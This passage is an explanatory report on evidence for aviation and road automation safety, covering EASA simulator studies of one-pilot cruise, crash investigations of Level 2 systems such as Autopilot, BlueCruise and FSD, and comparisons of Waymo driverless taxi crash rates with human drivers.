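Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested cruising with one pilot awake in an Airbus A320 simulator. They had planned for ten crews to fly twice each, but in ten months they recruited only five, who flew once each. The crews arrived at 3 a.m. after less than four hours' sleep on average. At 6:30 one pilot in each crew put on a sleep mask and lay back in the cockpit seat.

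Two crews completed the 150-minute segment and had an engine fire 40 minutes after it ended. For the other three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the flying pilot woke the sleeping pilot, and the engine fire started three minutes later. The table gives the average time from the start of the fire to each step.

| Step | Segment completed (2 crews) | Sleeper woken early (3 crews) |
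|---|---|---|
| Reduce the engine to idle | 0.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Press the fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Clear the fire warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The crews with a newly woken pilot carried out the urgent steps about as fast as the other crews. They took nearly four minutes longer to clear the warning, mostly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but Fischer and colleagues do not consider that step time-critical. This result, the most favorable to the proposal, suggests that a recently woken pilot can help with a well-practiced emergency, at least when a wide-awake colleague leads the work.

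In one of the three crews, however, the woken pilot judged himself unfit to act, and his colleague did both jobs. One failure in three tries is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 to 91 percent. The test was also fairly easy. The two woken pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had slept for 38 minutes on average and woke from light sleep about four minutes before the fire. Pilots woken from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably perform worse.

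Four of the five flying pilots reported high fatigue while they were alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. They had slept badly and could not have coffee, so being alone was only one possible cause. Some also moved less and called the cabin less often to avoid waking their colleague. On a real flight, this could make it harder for them to stay awake and for the cabin crew to notice if they fell asleep.

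Most of the pilots also found two and a half hours too long without a toilet break. A lone pilot has to stay strapped in, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average. If the flying pilot has to leave before the segment ends, a colleague who has just been woken and is still groggy is in charge. Shorter segments would solve this, but they would leave the resting pilot less time to sleep.

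### Choosing an airport alone

The same German researchers studied decisions in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how nine crews each flew two scenarios. In one, a passenger fell ill over the Atlantic while the weather closed Lisbon, the most likely place to land. In the other, the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems. The captain was always the resting pilot, but waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar instead of sleeping.

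All nine flying pilots dealt with the hydraulic failures correctly. Most found the medical emergency manageable, and most captains said the aircraft's displays quickly showed them what had gone wrong. But three of the nine rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failures at 8 or more out of 10, even though the autopilot was working. One switched the autopilot off by accident, then noticed and switched it back on.

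Choosing where to land was harder than following a checklist. Niedermeier and Buch report that in 8 of the 18 runs, the flying pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain to return to duty, and in 4 of those the crew later changed the choice of airport. One pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that it was closed, and saw the mistake only while explaining the plan to the captain. Another pilot waited, flying on toward Iceland until the captain was back on duty, and had fewer airports within easy reach as a result.

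The procedure barred returning captains from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, in case they were groggy. Captains broke this rule in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic runs. They had not been asleep, so they had little reason to wait. But a captain who has just woken up is still responsible for the flight and may find it just as hard to sit and watch. Captains may therefore not wait the full 15 minutes, even if the safety case depends on it.

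Designers can automate part of cross-checking, the practice of having a second person check an action or decision. A computer can compare a command to shut down an engine with the sensor readings and warn the pilot if they have chosen the wrong engine. Pilots in the experiment also suggested a system that would recommend airports based on weather, runway length and the aircraft's faults. Such a system might well have caught the Lisbon mistake.

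A colleague can also question a plan for reasons that no designer foresaw. Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that replaces this check, and a pilot who checks their own decision can easily repeat the original mistake. Replacing the second radiologist with a computer raises a similar problem in breast-cancer screening, but researchers there can compare the two arrangements on thousands of patients. A second pilot is still an imperfect check. On Air France 447, one copilot told the other to descend, but the aircraft still stalled.

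### Not demonstrated and not disproved

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not claim that the proposal is unsafe, and their study could not have shown that it was, because neither simulator experiment included a comparison group of crews with both pilots on duty throughout. The engine-fire test only compared pilots woken early with pilots woken on schedule.

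The outcome therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. The manufacturers had to show that the proposal was at least as safe as current practice, so missing evidence counted against them. If EASA had instead required opponents to show that it was more dangerous, the same experiments would not have proved that either, and the proposal might have gone ahead.

There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the manufacturers. Flying with two pilots is already very safe, and the main benefit of the change would be lower costs, so passengers lose little if EASA waits. The manufacturers also know the most about the new equipment. They did not give Zon and Roelen details of their monitors or of the systems meant to support handovers, so the researchers could not judge how well these would work. If others had to prove the change unsafe, the manufacturers would have gained by withholding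 these details.

Besides missing data, the verdict rests on the researchers' finding that the second pilot does particular jobs that nothing yet replaces, including quickly detecting subtle incapacitation and checking unusual decisions. This is a sound reason not to approve the proposal for today's cockpits.

It is harder to say whether every one of these jobs needs an equally good replacement. EASA's requirement concerns the overall level of safety, so a gain in one area could in principle offset a loss in another. For example, pilots who had slept might land more safely, and landing is riskier than cruising. Zon and Roelen could not say whether the proposal would leave pilots better rested overall. In the A320 experiment, only one of the two pilots who slept for the full segment was clearly less tired than his colleague afterward.

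Counting crashes before approval cannot show whether cruising with one pilot awake is as safe as cruising with two. Suppose fatal accidents that begin in the cruise happen once in 10 million flights. Showing with 95 percent confidence that one-pilot cruising is no worse would take about 30 million one-pilot flights without such an accident, or 82 years at 1,000 flights a day. Manufacturers have to rely on narrower evidence instead, such as how often a monitor misses a drowsy pilot and how well newly woken pilots make decisions. Experiments with far more crews, including a comparison group with both pilots on duty throughout, could provide much of this evidence.

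### Testing the new cockpit with two pilots

*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes how the researchers consulted all the main parties, including Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, as well as airlines, air-traffic controllers and pilots' unions. The subject was so sensitive that EASA kept the project away from public conferences and asked the project team to stop promoting its website.

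ALPA says airlines can introduce the one-pilot cruise only with reliable monitoring of the pilot and new automation to keep the aircraft safe until the sleeping pilot takes over. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, called the study a validation of its concerns but "not a final verdict". Pilots have an interest in keeping the jobs the proposal would remove, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots. The study supports the unions' concerns about monitoring and cross-checking, but it does not show that better equipment could never address them.

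EASA says it expected the result, because it had already told manufacturers that the cockpit would have to change. Its rulemaking now focuses on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights. In the longer term, it envisages a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload, monitors the crew's performance and alertness, detects incapacitation and guards against security threats. EASA will consider flights with fewer pilots awake only after this equipment has proved beneficial in normal two-pilot operations.

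This order makes sense because a second pilot can catch the equipment's mistakes while engineers count them. The engineers should see plenty of drowsiness. If the survey's average is right, a million flight hours would include about 2,000 cases of subtle incapacitation, and even a tenth as many would be useful. But the same million hours would probably include at most one sudden medical incapacitation, so engineers would still have to test the equipment on those in simulators. They also cannot learn from two-pilot flights how a pilot behaves after two hours alone in the cockpit, or how well a newly woken pilot copes with an unfamiliar emergency. Even if the Smart Cockpit works well, EASA would need separate evidence on both questions before letting the second pilot sleep.

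## Cars that steer while the driver supervises

Carmakers have sold millions of cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves while one driver, with no special training, watches the road and stays ready to take over. That driver may have two or three seconds to deal with a failure. Airline pilots in the cruise often have minutes, yet EASA has not agreed to let one pilot supervise an autopilot alone while a colleague sleeps.

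### The six levels

The SAE standard sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or steps in for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road and takes over whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
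| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot are all Level 2 systems. IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist.

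A car's automation level depends on who has to watch the road and has little to do with how well the car drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) tries to handle city streets, traffic lights and roundabouts, but it is Level 2 because the driver must supervise it. A shuttle that drives slowly around a fixed loop with nobody watching would be Level 4.

### Systems that step in for a moment

Two Level 0 systems leave the driver in charge and act only when a crash is near, much as Auto GCAS does in a fighter jet. Electronic stability control compares the direction the driver is steering with the direction the car is turning. If the car starts to skid, the computer brakes individual wheels to turn it back in the direction the driver is steering. Drivers cannot do this because they have one pedal for all four brakes. Automatic emergency braking uses a camera, radar or both to detect a vehicle or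 pedestrian ahead, and brakes if the driver does not.

*Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk*, a 2010 study by Charles Farmer of IIHS, compared otherwise similar cars with and without stability control. Cars with it had 33 percent fewer fatal crashes overall and 49 percent fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes. The United States has required stability control on new cars since the 2012 model year.

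Emergency braking reduces crashes. IIHS (2024) reports that, according to police records, Nissan Rogues with forward-collision warnings and emergency braking rear-ended other vehicles 49 percent less often than Rogues without them. In a separate study, described in IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, braking systems that recognize pedestrians cut pedestrian crashes by 27 percent.

The effect is smaller in insurance data. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, found that the same equipment reduced claims for damage to other vehicles by 8 percent on the Rogue and 13 percent on BMWs and Minis. Those claims include parking-lot scrapes and many other accidents that emergency braking cannot prevent, so the two sets of figures are compatible.

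### Looking for a benefit from supervised steering

HLDI and IIHS studied the same cars to see whether Level 2 systems prevent any further crashes. HLDI's insurance data cover 85 percent of private passenger vehicles in the United States. After accounting for emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, HLDI found no significant additional benefit from Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or BMW's Driving Assistant Plus. An earlier HLDI analysis of the Tesla Model S, described by IIHS in 2018, found that adding Autopilot lowered only claims for damage to the Tesla itself.

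Insurance claims do not show the type of road, so they could hide a benefit on highways. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore examined police-reported crashes per mile in 17 states, separating crashes on the highways these systems are meant for from crashes on slow roads where drivers rarely use them. The table compares Rogues with ProPILOT Assist to Rogues with only emergency braking (for rear-end crashes) or lane departure prevention (for lane departures).

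| Crash type | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Lane departures | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Something other than ProPILOT Assist must have caused much of the difference in crashes between Rogues with and without it, even though the highway figures alone look favorable to the system. The differences were larger on the roads where drivers were least likely to have it on. Better headlights are one possible cause, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist usually had them, and highway lane departures differed most in the dark. On BMWs, which Cicchino could test only for lane departures, the Level 2 system made no significant difference.

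These studies do not rule out a benefit, because neither had data on whether the system was on when a car crashed. If drivers used a system for 20 percent of their highway miles and it halved their crash rate on those miles, their overall highway crash rate would fall by only 10 percent, which is easy to miss. The cars were also 5 to 11 years old in 2024, and newer systems may do better. Still, supervised steering has not shown the large effects that similar studies found for stability control and emergency braking.

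### Autopilot

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021, after several cars using it hit emergency vehicles. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

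For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. Such a driver would have had at least 5 seconds in 59 of the crashes, and at least 10 seconds in 19 of those 59. In the 135 crashes with a record of the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers did not brake at all or braked less than a second before impact.

NHTSA studied crashes, so its figures leave out the times a driver took over soon enough to avoid one. They do show that many of the drivers who crashed had enough time to respond and did not use it. In the other 50 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than 5 seconds, and even an attentive driver might not have avoided some of them.

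Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. If they turned the wheel against its resistance, Autopilot stopped steering but left the cruise control on. NHTSA found 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have switched off the automatic steering this way without realizing it. In 43 of them, less than 5 seconds passed between the steering switching off and the crash. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

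Tesla recalled its cars with Autopilot in December 2023 and updated the software to monitor drivers more closely. In May 2026, NHTSA was still examining whether the update was sufficient, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management (2026).

### BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars at night in early 2024, killing one person in San Antonio and two in Philadelphia. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the computer before either impact. In each case, a driver ahead had swerved around the stopped cars moments earlier, although one of those drivers then lost control and hit a barrier.

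Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. At long range, its sensors might mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end crash. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect current emergency braking to respond to a stationary car when approaching it at high speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the main protection against hitting a stopped car on a highway at night, but may not have known this because the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

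A camera was meant to ensure that the driver kept watching the road, but it registered distraction only after the driver had looked away for 5 continuous seconds. A brief glance at the road restarted the count. At the 74.7 mph recorded in San Antonio, a car covers about 550 feet in 5 seconds. The camera also could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone held up in front of the road.

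The NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on BlueCruise. It also found other causes. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and the driver who died in San Antonio may have stopped in the center lane because of alcohol. The NTSB recommended that Ford detect short distractions that add up over time and keep emergency braking, which drivers could switch off, active whenever BlueCruise is on.

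NHTSA is separately investigating BlueCruise, and its *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) lists four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones. Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that the distance driven hands-free passed a billion miles in the fall of 2026. Four collisions are few for that distance, but nobody has a complete count of the crashes. The NTSB found that Ford's cars did not automatically report airbag deployments to the company, and that NHTSA's data on such crashes are probably incomplete.

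Many other carmakers' safeguards are no better. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024) reports that only one of the first 14 systems IIHS rated was "acceptable" at keeping drivers attentive and preventing misuse.

### Full Self-Driving

FSD relies entirely on cameras, and NHTSA is investigating whether it detects when their view is poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare. FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation.

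Another investigation, announced in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million cars and concerns drivers' reports of FSD running red lights and entering lanes of oncoming traffic. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson found three more deadly crashes in federal records, with key details redacted (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

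### Why Tesla's own figures are disputed

Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver, according to Electrek. That would make driving with FSD eight times safer. The FSD figure comes from 830 collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

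Tesla has used different definitions of a crash when comparing FSD with average drivers. It counted a crash with FSD if an airbag deployed, but counted an average driver's crash if a vehicle was towed, which often happens after milder crashes. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid an earlier Tesla comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups, and Tesla's advantage shrank from tenfold to about threefold.

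Much of the remaining advantage may come from the cars themselves. According to Carrier Management, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average for all American vehicles is 12.8, and newer cars of every make are more likely to have emergency braking. Tesla also publishes figures for its own cars driven by hand, which are a fairer comparison. But drivers can still switch FSD off in difficult traffic, and the hardest miles then count as manual driving.

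Drivers use FSD most on highways, where cars crash less per mile, so comparing it with average driving on all roads makes it look safer than it is. A shift away from highways can make it look less safe. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, counts 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier. It reports that crashes grew faster than miles, but also that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent, which would raise the crash rate even if the software had not changed.

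Tesla also counts a crash as involving FSD only if the system was on within 5 seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD makes a mistake and the driver takes over 8 seconds before impact, Tesla's figures don't count the crash against FSD. Outsiders cannot correct for these problems because NHTSA does not require carmakers to report how many miles their cars drive. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require mileage reporting (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

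Tesla has also offered European regulators *Article 39*, which reports that the company's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD. With 95 percent confidence, this rules out a rate higher than about one such collision per 265,000 miles. That is too few miles to show that FSD does better than the average American driver, who has one major collision per 660,000 miles by Tesla's own figure.

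These objections show that Tesla has not established how much safer driving with FSD is than driving by hand, if it is safer at all, but they don't show that it is more dangerous. Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD and an attentive driver together, so it could not show how safely FSD would drive alone.

### Why drivers miss failures

Drivers quickly learn how little attention a system requires of them. In a monthlong study described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), people using Volvo's Pilot Assist were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when they drove without it. Some also learned to satisfy the system's attention checks while doing something else.

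Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a test-track experiment in which drivers supervised a car that steered well for about half an hour. Then the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed an obstacle that their own car would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit it, although they had their eyes on the road and many had their hands on the wheel. They apparently expected the car to deal with it. Better cameras would catch the San Antonio driver's glances at a screen, but they cannot detect when a driver who is watching the road trusts the car too much.

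A driver who does react still needs time to take over. In 2019, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers about 280 feet in that time. In most of these experiments, an alarm prompted drivers to take over. Level 2 drivers may get no alarm, in which case they first have to notice that something is wrong.

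The pattern extends beyond cars. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, found that more automation improved people's performance and lowered their workload while the automation worked. When it failed, people with more automation did worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was greatest when automation went from supplying information to choosing or carrying out actions, as in the step from a lane warning to automatic steering.

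Jamieson and Skraaning challenged this result in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to skilled people doing complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested what happens when automation fails.

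The challenge is a good reason to do further tests before applying the meta-analysis to reactors, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that the meta-analysis applies to cars. Reactor operators work in trained teams with written procedures and usually have minutes to respond. Drivers are more like the laboratory volunteers, and the crashes that NHTSA and the NTSB investigated fit the meta-analysis well.

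### When better automation makes things worse

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, quote the psychologist Peter Hancock's warning that people who seldom have to respond "will rarely respond when required". A more reliable system could therefore cause more crashes. The number of crashes equals the number of dangerous failures multiplied by the share that the driver misses, and that share may rise faster than failures fall. The invented figures below are for a driver who covers 13,000 miles a year.

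| Dangerous failures per million miles | One driver faces a failure | Share missed | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about once a month | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | every 9 months | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| 10 | every 8 years | 12% | 1.2 |
| 1 | every 77 years | 50% | 0.5 |

When failures fall from 100 to 10 per million miles, the driver misses fifteen times as large a share of them, so crashes rise by 50%. Over the whole table, failures become a thousand times rarer, but crashes fall by only half.

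Suppose the same driver would have 0.7 crashes per million miles without the system. Then only the last version is safer than driving by hand, with 0.5 crashes per million miles when the supervising driver misses half of the failures. The carmaker still should not remove the driver yet, because the car alone would have one crash per million miles.

Nobody has measured how the share of missed failures changes. Experimenters cannot wait eight years for a failure, so they usually stage one within an hour or so. Their results probably understate how poorly drivers respond to something they have never seen.

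### Holding automation back

Young and Stanton conclude that designers should skip the middle levels of automation. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, people keep full control of a task until a computer can take it over completely and with perfect reliability. Until then, designers use the same sensors to help the driver. For example, a computer could show how fast the gap to the car ahead is closing, which people judge badly, instead of adjusting the car's speed. The principle allows stability control because it does a narrow job that drivers cannot do.

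The usual objection to waiting, that more people will die in the meantime, is strong for cars that drive themselves but weaker for Level 2 systems. Researchers have found no convincing evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes, and drivers can have emergency braking without them. Young and Stanton cite models by Kalra and Groves in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, but they note that such models may leave out the problems of supervision.

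The last row of the invented table is a better argument against the principle. In that row, the driver and computer together are safer than either alone, so more crashes would happen if a carmaker held the system back. It is unknown whether any real system has reached that point, because no carmaker has published both a complete count of its system's crashes and a fair human benchmark to compare it with.

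Design can also help drivers supervise. Some systems, including BlueCruise and ProPILOT Assist, stay on when the driver adjusts the steering. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* describes an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, in which drivers with such systems were 40 to 48 percent less likely to take their hands off the wheel in stressful situations. But these figures come from answers to an online survey, and two BlueCruise drivers still hit stopped cars without steering at all.

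The condition for removing the driver should be that the car causes less harm than people would in the same operating conditions. Requiring perfect reliability is too strict. Driverless taxis do crash, but IIHS found that Waymo's had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Young and Stanton also expected full automation of driving to take several decades, but Waymo already runs taxis without drivers in 11 American metropolitan areas.

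With that change, the principle is a sensible default for cars sold to the public. Companies still need people to supervise their cars during development, and 25 of the 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police happened during supervised driving. But a company can train its test drivers, limit their shifts and tell them where the software tends to fail, while a carmaker can't count on doing any of this with its customers.

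## Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

A driverless taxi has no person at the wheel to notice and correct its failures, so the computer by itself has to do less harm than people do when they drive in the same places. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google, because other American operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive without a person at the wheel.

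### Building a fair comparison

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving. The comparison required crash counts and mileage for both Waymo and human drivers. Crash counts alone are misleading when a fleet is growing. In Los Angeles, Waymo's crashes tripled while its crash rate per mile fell, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026).

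The comparison also has to count the same kinds of crashes for driverless taxis and human drivers. Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers mostly report crashes to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage is substantial. Kusano and colleagues therefore compared crashes with an injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment, which both sets of records capture fairly well.

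A fair comparison also requires similar roads. The researchers took human crashes and mileage from official records for the areas where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways and heavy vehicles. They then adjusted for where in each city the taxis drive. For example, if people crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and eight times per million downtown, a taxi service that does 70 percent of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with a human rate of 6.2 crashes per million miles.

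Analysts comparing driverless taxis with human drivers can easily be wrong by a factor of almost two if they count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100. A taxi that drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car has done as well as they have, but it looks twice as bad if the analyst divides the human crashes by the miles of both drivers. According to Waymo, American drivers in 2022 had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles crashed per million miles, which is the right figure to compare with the taxis' crash rate.

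Finally, NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers divide the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. They do not adjust the rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, because nobody has a good estimate of how many of those go unreported.

Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo had significantly fewer crashes of all three kinds than human drivers. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). They found no significant increase in any of 11 types of crash.

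### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo uses the same method for its public data hub, which now covers 271.3 million driverless miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The totals in the first three rows below are approximate because they are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
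|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury, one vehicle rear-ending another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

Waymo had only three serious crashes, so chance could have made it look safer or less safe than it is. If crashes happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. At 95 percent confidence, a count of 3 is compatible with a true average between 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing these limits by 58 gives 1 to 15 percent of the human rate, or 85 to 99 percent fewer serious crashes.

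Waymo's count of 3 serious crashes may be a little low, because this row includes only crashes with a police report that records a death or an incapacitating injury. Federal reports list at least five driverless Waymo crashes in these areas with injuries that the company described as serious or fatal. In one, in June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo stopped at a red light, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to the hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Even if the count were 10, Waymo would have had 83 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

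The correction for unreported human crashes makes little difference either. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82.

### Why IIHS found a smaller difference

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study that IIHS published in July 2026, used a different method and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The researchers read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and considered whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. They judged that 22 percent of the 736 genuine crashes on public roads were, or might have been, serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million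 miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

The researchers were sure about only 25 of these 64 cases and marked the other 39 "maybe", but they counted them all to avoid favoring Waymo. With the 25 clear cases alone, the reduction would have been 88 percent. The human average gives most weight to Phoenix and Los Angeles, where people drive the most, while Waymo drove mainly in Phoenix and San Francisco. Reweighting the human figures by Waymo's mileage to correct for this changes the result only from 68 to 67 percent.

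The overall figure is smaller mainly because most of these crashes injured nobody. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, they found 81 percent fewer, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent. In many minor crashes, another driver hits the taxi, and a computer can do less to prevent those. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often.

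The results for individual cities differ much more.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the independent figures are slightly more favorable to Waymo than the company's own. The Austin figure is almost meaningless because it is based on only 2 crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. Waymo's true crash rate there could have been anywhere from 87 percent lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in and around Austin.

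In San Francisco, Waymo drove mostly within the city, but the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark, weighted toward the streets its taxis use, is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 presumably comes from comparing dense city streets with the wider region.

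Waymo's benchmark is better in principle because it estimates how often people would crash on the streets where the taxis drive. But it relies on a more complicated adjustment and is several times as high as the regional average, so it deserves scrutiny. The case for Waymo does not depend on it, since the company's cars had 76 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than even the lower IIHS benchmark.

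### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries.

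Liability claims reflect responsibility better than crash counts do, because someone who runs into the back of a stationary taxi usually has no claim against its owner. This may be why the reduction in property claims is larger than the 68 percent reduction that IIHS found. Waymo helped with the claims study, but it has little control over how many people demand compensation.

Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

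### Deaths

Driverless Waymos were involved in two fatal crashes through June 2026, and in a third that August.

- On January 19, 2025, a Waymo was part of a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco that NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Waymo's federal report, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives the taxi's speed as zero.
- On September 14, 2025, an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, slowed for a pedestrian before turning right. Boing Boing (2025) relays the company's account that a motorcyclist ran into the back of it, and that less than a second later another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove away.
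- On August 7, 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into the path of a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, adds that the taxi was empty and slowed before it hit him.

Nobody has shown that a Waymo caused any of these deaths. A fair comparison still has to include them, because the human benchmark also counts deaths in crashes where the driver did nothing wrong.

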